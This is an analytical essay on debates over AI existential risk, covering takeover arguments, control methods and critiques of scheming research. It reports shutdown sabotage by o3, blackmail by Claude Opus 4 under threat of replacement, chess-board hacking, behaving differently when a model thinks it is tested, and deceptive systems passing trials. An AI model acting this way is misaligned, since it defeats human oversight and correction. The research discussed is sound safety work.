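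Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on the history of computer security, and the comparison is the weakest part of their case. When hackers find a flaw in a program, its makers can often fix it within days and send the fix to everyone. A vaccine takes months at best, and many people may die in the meantime. Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months could therefore matter much more in biology than in software. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limits on access might help in the short run.

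Their definition of "extraordinary" intervention also creates a problem for their argument. They say that such intervention tends to restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden those who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of making law. Screening DNA orders has the first two features, since nearly all the customers are honest scientists, but that doesn't make it a bad idea. This suggests that whether a measure is acceptable depends on how much it burdens people and whether a legislature has approved it, and some limits on AI models might be acceptable by that standard too.

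They concede that governments have done far too little to build resilience, and they blame a slow and divided American state. Since then, the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which earned "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a Science article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government is contributing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. If the two companies pay in full, they will provide two-thirds of the funding for a lab meant partly to prevent misuse of their own products.

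## Why do critics reject a takeover by AI agents as science fiction?

Unlike a biological attack planned with a chatbot, a takeover by AI systems would have no human attacker. Critics who think the biological risk is merely overrated are often more dismissive of a takeover. In a social media thread, Bender called the idea that text-generating machines will become conscious and turn on humanity "unscientific nonsense" and told people who want science fiction to read a good book or go to the cinema.

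The safety researchers' argument, which Vold and Harris summarised, needs no conscious machine. It has four steps:

1. Companies build highly capable AI systems, which can plan over long periods, run software and influence people.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that differ from what their makers intended.
3. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so these systems tend to do both.
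4. People notice too late, or lack the means to stop them.

OpenAI produced a harmless example of step 2 in 2016. It trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the program learned to circle one spot, hitting the same targets over and over, without finishing the race.

Bostrom's paperclip story illustrates step 3. In the version in AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, somebody asks a very powerful AI to make exactly one million paper clips. The limit doesn't make the order safe, because the AI can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. It keeps acquiring materials and computers to check, and it resists anyone who tries to switch it off.

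People who accept all four steps still disagree about how likely disaster is. *The Problem*, a statement from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt the technology, while Vold and Harris would say only that the danger is possible. Takeover is also just one route to disaster, and Nielsen (2025) thinks that people who find a rogue AI implausible often wrongly dismiss existential risk.

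A critic needs to refute only one step, and different critics choose different ones.

### Can a language model want anything?

Bender and Gebru dispute step 2, because they deny that a language model has goals of its own. In 2020 Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller explained why with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It copes well with small talk. But when a bear attacks the person at the other end and they ask how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

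Bender and Koller thought that a language model, like the octopus, learns the form of language without the meaning. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors took the same view in "Stochastic Parrots" a year later. If they are right, a chatbot that writes "I want to be free" has produced a likely sentence and doesn't want anything.

The story is a poor guide to what the models can do, since today's chatbots readily give advice about bears and sticks, presumably because people have written so much about both. It may still be right about meaning, but a takeover doesn't obviously depend on meaning. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two uses of "agent". For computer scientists, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and turns it into actions. Philosophers usually ask for more, such as intentions that the agent has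 thought over.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was an agent only in the computer scientists' sense. Nobody believes it wanted to win, but its opponents were wise to assume it would protect its king and exploit their mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such things "intentional systems" because we can predict them by treating them as if they had purposes. Spiegel adds that we can do this without holding them morally responsible, so it remains open who is responsible for any harm they cause.

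The takeover argument therefore requires goal-directed behaviour, which Deep Blue had, but not consciousness. The science writer Philip Ball, who wrote the Prospect essay on AI doom, points out that very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious. The sceptics may well be right, but this doesn't refute any of the argument's four steps.

A better version of the objection is that language models may not have stable goals. Deep Blue always played to win, but a language model will play a banker in one conversation and a pirate in the next. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare it to an actor who improvises convincingly as a gangster, which tells us little about what the actor believes or would do offstage. If no goal lasts from one conversation to the next, it is hard to see how a system would work towards power for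 months or years.

One reply is that companies connect AI agents to real email accounts and servers, so an agent that is only "playing" a criminal can do real damage, unlike an actor with a prop gun. Another is that developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for finishing long tasks, which should make them more persistent. Summerfield and colleagues accept that systems trained in this way are prone to pursue the wrong thing when developers specify the reward badly. They also accept that agents already set themselves intermediate goals, such as downloading a software library needed for a coding problem. This is very far from seizing a power grid, but it shows that agents can adopt goals nobody gave them, whether or not they understand what they write.

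### Does "intelligence" mean anything here?

Other critics dispute step 1 and the assumption that a more intelligent system is automatically more powerful. Bender (2026) points out that people apply the term "artificial intelligence" to programs that predict the shape of proteins, choose chess moves, translate text, recommend products and match photographs of faces, and says the term still has no precise definition. If these technologies are unrelated, progress in one is little evidence of progress in the others, and no single "AI" is advancing towards superintelligence.

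Ball makes a similar complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that matches people at any mental task. He says its advocates tend to leave out empathy and emotional intelligence and keep the abilities that companies can measure and sell. He calls the resulting list arbitrary and "scientifically meaningless" as a description of human intelligence.

Gebru and Torres advise building systems for defined tasks. This is closer to the safety researchers' position than either side usually admits, since both warn companies not to build a system that nobody can test.

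Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face), has made the most careful version of the objection. She wrote in 2019 that without more insight into intelligence, "such speculations will remain in the realm of science fiction". *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) quotes the passage with approval. Mitchell finds it odd to imagine a machine that can outwit all of humanity but takes an order to make paper clips literally. In her view, a machine that clever would need common sense, which would stop it from making that mistake.

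The AI Futures Project, which expects superintelligence within years, answers the complaint about definitions by citing a 2017 spoof paper in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has many dimensions, so there may be no right answer to whether a long thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. In the same way, the AI Futures Project says, there may be no right answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

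The joke works when one thing beats another on nearly every measure, as a jumbo jet does. Present AI systems are more like the snake, because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. But an AI that could break into computers, earn money and persuade people to keep it running would be dangerous even if nobody could agree on how intelligent it was, so the takeover argument doesn't need an overall score.

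The objection is stronger against arguments in which superintelligence can overcome any obstacle. The AI Futures Project writes that once AI companies have superintelligence, they can use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape, but doesn't explain how. Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, borrows a test for such claims, which is to replace the word "superintelligence" with "magic" and see whether the meaning changes. Making that replacement in the AI Futures Project's claim hardly changes its meaning.

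Melanie Mitchell's point about common sense can also be disputed, because an AI might understand exactly what people meant and still do what its training rewarded, just as a salesman on commission may push an extended warranty he knows the customer doesn't need. Nobody has shown that understanding what people want leads to wanting to give it to them. In people the two tend to develop together, which is some evidence for her view, but children and AI models learn in very different ways.

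### Narayanan and Kapoor on keeping control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of the argument than most critics do. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, so they accept step 1, but they dispute the idea that a very capable system must end up with a lot of power. Researchers who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power, so they try to give powerful systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from getting that much power, which challenges steps 3 and 4.

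Most of the critics' methods for controlling AI come from ordinary engineering. Under the "principle of least privilege", a program gets access only to what it needs for its job, so an agent that books meetings cannot move money. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Designers can make actions reversible, auditors can check a system's record, and a simpler, more reliable AI can monitor a stronger one. The critics don't want a human to approve every action, because that either makes the system too slow to compete or leads people to approve actions without checking them, as some of the Israeli officers who described Lavender said had happened.

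They also doubt that anyone would hand important decisions to an AI like the paperclip maximiser, because they expect organisations to give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less. Suppose a company tells a robot to fetch paper clips from the shop as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the clips. In the critics' view, the company would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

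The obvious difficulty is that a deceptive system would pass every early trial if it behaved well only while it had little power, just as an employee who plans to embezzle money behaves well during probation. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's inner workings, which no employer can do to an employee, and they can use AI to detect AI deception. These methods are a real advantage, though nobody yet knows how well they will work on much more capable models.

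Their confidence also depends on who is adopting the technology. AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals choosing a tool to detect sepsis, although the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to decide. In its scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

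This criticism concerns a gap that Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified abilities and has its own dynamics. Yet armies have the strongest reasons to give machines power quickly, and the Pentagon has already clashed with one supplier over limits on use. Outside the military, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to keep AI under control, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They admit that the market didn't prevent harm from social media, where it is hard to prove what caused the harm. It is also doubtful that the market will restrain the AI companies themselves, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

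Narayanan and Kapoor also base their case on a prediction that people working with AI will keep matching AI alone at most tasks, except those like chess where speed is decisive. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog reply, cites chess as evidence against this. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer and argued for years that they beat the strongest computers, but according to the blog, the human had become useless by about 2013. The reply also cites protein structure prediction, where Google DeepMind's AlphaFold raised accuracy from about 40% to about 90%, even though speed was not the main obstacle.

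AlphaFold, however, is weak evidence for a takeover. It predicts protein structures far better than any biologist, but it has no power, because biologists decide what to ask it and what to do with the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which people keep this kind of control over AI.

Persuasion is a harder test for Narayanan and Kapoor, since a system that can persuade people may not need any other kind of power. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that such tests are weak evidence, because people often give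 to charity willingly. The result doesn't strictly refute their prediction, but it makes it look much less likely to hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, though they don't call a takeover impossible. They use "speculative" for a risk whose true value may be zero, where research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. They contrast this with a forecast of nuclear war, which measurements can't settle because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

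*AI is Not Normal Technology* groups a takeover by AI agents with nuclear war rather than science fiction. That seems more accurate, because companies and governments are still deciding what AI to build and how much power to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they describe AI as a tool that "we can and should remain in control of", and the "should" is advice that people may not follow.

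### Does it matter that the story began as fiction?

Ball traces the idea of machines that destroy their makers to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. *Blade Runner* and the *Terminator* films followed. Ball thinks AI companies have exploited this tradition, and that it helps explain why journalists respond to predictions of doom with so little scepticism.

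Grba traces the idea of runaway AI through the work of scientists. The mathematician John von Neumann considered it in the 1940s and rejected it. Two decades later Jack Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, was among those who later turned this into the "singularity", a moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition.

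None of this is an argument against any of the four steps. Where a story came from doesn't tell us whether it is true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and the physicist Leo Szilard read it shortly before he worked out in 1933 how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Critics also don't apply the rule consistently. People have feared killer robots since at least Čapek, and *Slaughterbots* is fiction, but many critics want to ban autonomous weapons.

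The history of failed predictions is a somewhat better argument. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as technological disasters that people expected to end civilisation, though none has. Ball adds in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. This poor record is a fair reason to ask for more evidence for new predictions. But nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the record was bound to look poor. Palladium also concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which we have to judge separately.

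Grba does engage with the reasoning when he discusses Bostrom. He sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue one goal would invent the concept of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. He is probably right, but step 3 doesn't require that. The paperclip AI's only goal is still paper clips, and it gathers power because power helps it make them. Grba has a stronger point when he says that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would arise. He also grants that engineers may hand critical tasks to AI without adequate controls, and thinks companies are already doing so with flawed systems. This covers much of step 4, but it doesn't involve a machine that seeks power.

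### The dispute over tests for "scheming"

Since about 2024, safety researchers have tried to replace the stories with experiments that test whether AI models scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals that people did not intend. Clear evidence of scheming would mean that step 2 and part of step 3 had already happened, at least in the laboratory.

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported a test of whether models would let people turn them off. While working through simple maths problems on a computer, each model learned that the computer would shut down if it continued. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 runs out of 100. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 still sabotaged it in 7.

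The following month, Anthropic published a more lurid test in which 16 leading models handled email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

Summerfield and colleagues replied in July. All twelve worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, so they were criticising people in their own field. They compared the tests to research in the 1960s and 1970s on whether apes could learn language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, which caused great excitement. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim, and that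 Nim mostly repeated signs until he got food or a tickle.

They think that research on scheming relies too much on striking anecdotes, seldom includes a proper comparison group, and lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming. Their favourite example is a famous story about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind. A researcher had suggested using the hiring site, and did the browsing. They make more specific objections to the tests themselves:

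| Test | What the models did | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding abilities | Gave wrong answers after an instruction to do so | The result shows only that models follow instructions |
| Chess against a much stronger program | o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games | The finding holds for o3, but the researchers also counted surprising moves as hacking, and these may just be bad moves |
| Shutdown during maths problems | Sometimes overwrote the shutdown command | The model had two conflicting instructions and wavered between them |
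| Blackmail | Threatened to reveal an affair | The scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure |
| Recognising tests | Told transcripts of tests from real conversations better than chance | Sorting transcripts doesn't show that a model knows when it is in a test |

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, ran an experiment that month that supported the objection to the shutdown test. They told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly that obeying the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and it complied every time. Palisade responded in September with tests of more models and more wordings. Some models still interfered with the shutdown after clear instructions not to, in up to 97% of runs under one set of conditions, though Palisade agreed that the wording made a big difference.

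Critics are right that these tests don't measure how often a model would do such things in ordinary work. Anthropic said that it knew of no blackmail of this kind in real use. The blackmail rate also varied with what the model wrote about its situation. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This could mean that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, or that it treats obvious fiction differently. We can't tell which from these figures, because what a model writes about its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

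The explanation that a model was only following conflicting instructions is only partly reassuring, because real employers often give such instructions. A company that tells an agent to finish a job at all costs, and later tries to stop it, has unintentionally recreated the conditions of Palisade's experiment. If the agent then disables the off switch, the company has a serious problem whether or not the agent was scheming.

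Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss a takeover as fiction. They write that scheming is possible in theory and that they want better experiments because they take existential risk seriously. One experiment they suggest would give a model the same kind of conflict as the shutdown tests, but on a harmless subject, such as an instruction to recommend one dessert followed by news that another is better. If models waver as often over desserts as over their own shutdown, the shutdown results are weak evidence of self-preservation. If they resist more when told to switch themselves off, conflicting instructions can't be the whole explanation.

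## Do critics reject every route from AI to human extinction?

Someone who thinks an AI takeover is science fiction may still think AI could help kill millions of people through a nuclear war, a pandemic or the slow failure of governments. Unlike a takeover, these don't require a machine that pursues its own aims. Several critics accept one or more of these dangers, though they seldom say whether any of them could cause human extinction.

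### Flawed machines and nuclear weapons

Four AI researchers, not ethicists, wrote the July 2023 Noema essay. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar belong to Mila, a Quebec research institute whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, had just signed the extinction statement they were criticising.

Critics accept that AI could kill millions. If a government let software launch nuclear weapons, the software might do something nobody expected, and they think a flawed system is more likely to cause this than a superintelligent one. They compare such a system to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off its bombs whenever events match the conditions stored on a tape.

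They say a rogue superintelligence that kills everyone is "not an impossibility" but extremely unlikely. They argue from the history of extinctions that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, for example, probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. In their account, one species destroys another by taking its resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. They then consider whether AI could do each of these to humans.

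AI doesn't compete with us for resources, because we supply its electricity and chips. It could do without us only if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation all ran automatically, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. AI could hunt us only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, which governments would first have to build and hand over. The damage AI does to the environment depends on how many data centres people decide to build. The researchers call these steps "checkpoints", because people would see the danger growing and could intervene.

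They add that a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve us because it would depend on us, as we depend on plants for oxygen. The comparison is less comforting than they intend, because humans have cleared a great deal of forest despite needing plants. An AI that needed engineers to run its power stations would have no obvious need for eight billion other people.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) test the checkpoints argument and two others, which they call the Distraction Argument and the Argument from Human Frailty. They are not neutral, because one of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. But they write out each argument as numbered premises, so readers can check their reasoning.

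They find the later checkpoints unconvincing. Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at Google's parent company, said in 2016 that people would notice a murderous AI and turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could copy itself beforehand, make money on financial markets and hack into weapons facilities. This is a weak reply, because it credits the machine with whatever ability the story needs. (Schmidt has since called AI an existential risk himself, mainly because people might misuse it.)

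Their doubts about the earliest checkpoint, the decision to build such a machine, are much stronger. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a doomsday computer is "don't build one". To follow it, people would have to recognise the dangerous system in advance, but developers struggle to predict what new models can do. Competing companies would then have to agree to stop, and no leading lab joined the pause that the institute proposed in 2023. This objection assumes only that companies want to stay ahead of their rivals, and it doesn't depend on any claim about superintelligence.

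### Routes that need no takeover

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who linked existing AI to threats to humanity when she criticised the pause letter, had set out her reasons a year earlier. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Toby Ord's concept of a risk factor, which is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes us less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, because it could push countries into using nuclear weapons or developing worse ones.

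They describe several ways existing AI could do this. An AI arms race could raise tension between nuclear states until one of them strikes first. Social media algorithms that spread false claims could make people refuse vaccines in the next pandemic, or help block action on climate change. Governments could use AI surveillance to maintain the kind of permanent dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. For surveillance, they rely partly on reports by the AI Now Institute, so this existential risk research draws directly on the work of AI ethics critics.

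The links in these chains are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much difference AI makes. Without an estimate, almost anything that worsens politics would count as a risk factor, such as a bad television channel. They also admit that one link, AI's help in designing pathogens, was speculative when they wrote.

Some critics accept that AI could contribute to extinction indirectly. The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) think that extinction talk crowds out attention to present harms, yet in *AI and the falling sky* they write that misinformation can increase existential risks. For example, false claims can weaken support for climate policy, and conspiracy theories can help diseases spread. They also note that more powerful AI takes more energy to run, while AI might speed up green technology, so its overall effect on the climate could be good or bad.

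Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the fullest account of how smaller harms might add up. She starts from a division that many people in the debate take for granted. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this division is a mistake. She distinguishes two hypotheses:

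- On the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence escaping control, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects for good.
- On the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to recover, until some further shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

Her example of the second is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made it almost impossible to agree on facts, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments struggling with crises at home fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

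Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. But the world economy also recovered quickly, with output back above its pre-pandemic level by 2021, and global connections also carry vaccines, food and money to the places that need them. Her scenario makes a worldwide collapse easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, which it would have to be to count as an existential catastrophe.

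Almost every harm in Kasirzadeh's story appears on the critics' lists, so they could accept the accumulative hypothesis without retracting anything they have said about superintelligence. Few have done so explicitly. Joy Buolamwini uses "x-risk" for harm that can befall a single person, but Kasirzadeh means harm on the same scale as safety researchers do and differs from them only on how it would come about.

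The Australian philosopher Seth Lazar, Arvind Narayanan, and Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, stressed the danger of concentrated power in their 2023 reply to the extinction statement. They argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power. The heads of AI companies who signed the statement were well placed to do that, and some of the rules they wanted would have strengthened their position. This is a route to tyranny, perhaps a permanent one, but the three critics did not claim that it leads to extinction.

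| Route | What would have to happen | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue superintelligence | An AI with its own aims defeats every attempt to stop it | The Noema writers think it possible but extremely unlikely; Bender calls it nonsense |
| AI in nuclear forces | Faulty software launches weapons | The Noema writers, who expect millions of deaths and not extinction |
| AI as a risk factor | AI makes war, pandemics or climate change worse | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen; Jecker and colleagues in the case of misinformation |
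| Accumulating failures | Many smaller harms leave society unable to survive a shock | Kasirzadeh; many critics accept the separate harms |
| Concentrated power | A few people use AI to dominate everyone else | Whittaker, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, none of whom predicts extinction from it |

In all but the first of these, people do something careless or malicious. Some sceptics conclude that we needn't spend much on research into takeover or superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning as the Argument from Human Frailty, which holds that AI can threaten our existence only if people are reckless, ignorant or wicked. We can therefore reduce the threat by reducing those failings, which, on this argument, we have other reasons to do anyway.

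They object to the last step, because people might have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. If the argument's defenders call every mistake a human failing, including a failure to foresee what a new system will do, the first premise becomes trivially true. Both objections are fair, but the argument still supports good practical advice in some cases, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which makes sense whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

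### Torres on superintelligence

Émile Torres, who wrote *The TESCREAL Bundle* with Gebru, studies the history of ideas about human extinction and attacks the ideology behind many of the warnings about AI. But Torres has also suggested that a superintelligence could well kill us all if anyone managed to build one, while doubting that today's language models lead to one. Torres therefore seems to disagree with Bender about the danger of such a machine but agree with her that it isn't close.

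Torres also disputes what should count as extinction. Nick Bostrom, in a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, defines an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential. If intelligent machines replaced humans and flourished, that might not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition. Torres thinks our species' disappearance would be a disaster whatever came next, and suspects that some people who warn about extinction would not mind it if the right successors took over. Kasirzadeh avoids the problem by writing about "humanity" instead.

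### Where do the probabilities come from?

Estimates of p(doom) are personal judgements, because there are no past cases to count. The best-known figure comes from a survey of machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over the next century.

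Jecker and colleagues make this objection by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who himself warns of AI catastrophe. He wrote that one can consult "actuarial statistics" on asteroid strikes but not on a disaster caused by AI. Jecker and colleagues compare the alarm about AI to a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head. The hare decides that the Earth is ending and starts a stampede that nearly drives all the animals into the sea.

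Yet they make comparisons without giving evidence themselves. They call it plausible that nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant microbes are at least as likely as AI to threaten our existence, and reasonable to suppose that huge benefits from AI are at least as likely as a catastrophe. Their conclusion is also much milder than their story suggests. They want people to take AI's existential risk seriously, alongside other dangers and without assuming that longtermism is the best response.

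Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 for articles on AI and existential risk. They found 233 records and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers that met their criteria. They report "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of when AI would pass a catastrophic tipping point. This is a fair warning about those papers, but they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so their sample leaves out many of the arguments that critics most often attack.

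The size of the probability matters because people multiply it by the number of lives at stake. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills all eight billion of us. The expected loss is 8,000 lives. If we also count a quadrillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected loss rises to a billion lives, which outweighs nearly every present harm. By this reasoning, any probability above zero can justify anything if the outcome is bad enough. The Noema writers compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation is too terrible to risk.

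The comparison is a good objection to anyone who relies on tiny probabilities and enormous futures, but not to someone who believes the 5% figure. At 5%, the expected loss is 400 million people now alive, without counting future generations, and governments plan for much less likely disasters. The objection therefore works only if the probability really is tiny. The Noema writers think it is because of their checkpoints, but "extremely unlikely" is itself an estimate that isn't based on measurement.

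### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Meredith Whittaker said in 2023 that a "ghost story" about AI was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. The Noema essay gives the most detailed account of how this might happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people copy each other's concerns. The essay also gives an example of a direct conflict. Limits on the open release of AI models might help prevent a runaway system, but they could also protect monopolies and make models harder to inspect.

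The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. He grants that resources are limited but thinks this is a reason to study the risks together, to avoid wasteful specialisation.

Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms is partly a question of fact. Swoboda and colleagues divide the Distraction Argument, which claims that it does, into four alleged effects of such talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, public discussion that companies steer towards the future, and laws aimed at future systems. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it draws attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and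 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of extinction. They conclude that the argument mostly lacks evidence, though they allow that some distraction is possible.

California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to tell whether extinction warnings distract legislators from other problems. The bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have made companies test their largest models for catastrophic risks. Bareis and colleagues cite it as a sign that extinction talk was already shaping policy, and report critics' view that such bills steer American debate towards speculative threats. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024, the same month he signed laws against deepfakes. The campaigners lost, but the veto doesn't show how much time legislators had spent on the bill instead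 of on other issues.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. They were randomly assigned to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was, and how much it would matter.

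The table gives the average change among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group. "Clear" means the effect remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28, clear | +0.25, clear |
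| AI's ability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18, clear | +0.12, not clear |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42, just short of clear | +0.11, not clear |

If anything, the headlines made people slightly more worried about what AI can do now. The drop of 0.42 was the only result that suggested distraction, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 people. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so one stray result is unsurprising. In the third experiment, every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

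This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people care less about biased software or lost jobs. But the critics' complaint is mostly about legislators, regulators and funders, whom the experiments did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the study, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms. The experiments also did not test whether extinction stories displace other coverage. The control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that prints five stories about extinction may drop five others.

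Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that searches for AI ethics had grown or held steady after the extinction warnings, and that organisations working on present harms continued to receive money. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two. In 2021 it had given the League $570,000 over five years and DAIR $1 million over three. Greater interest in existential risk was associated with modestly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and modestly fewer for copyright.

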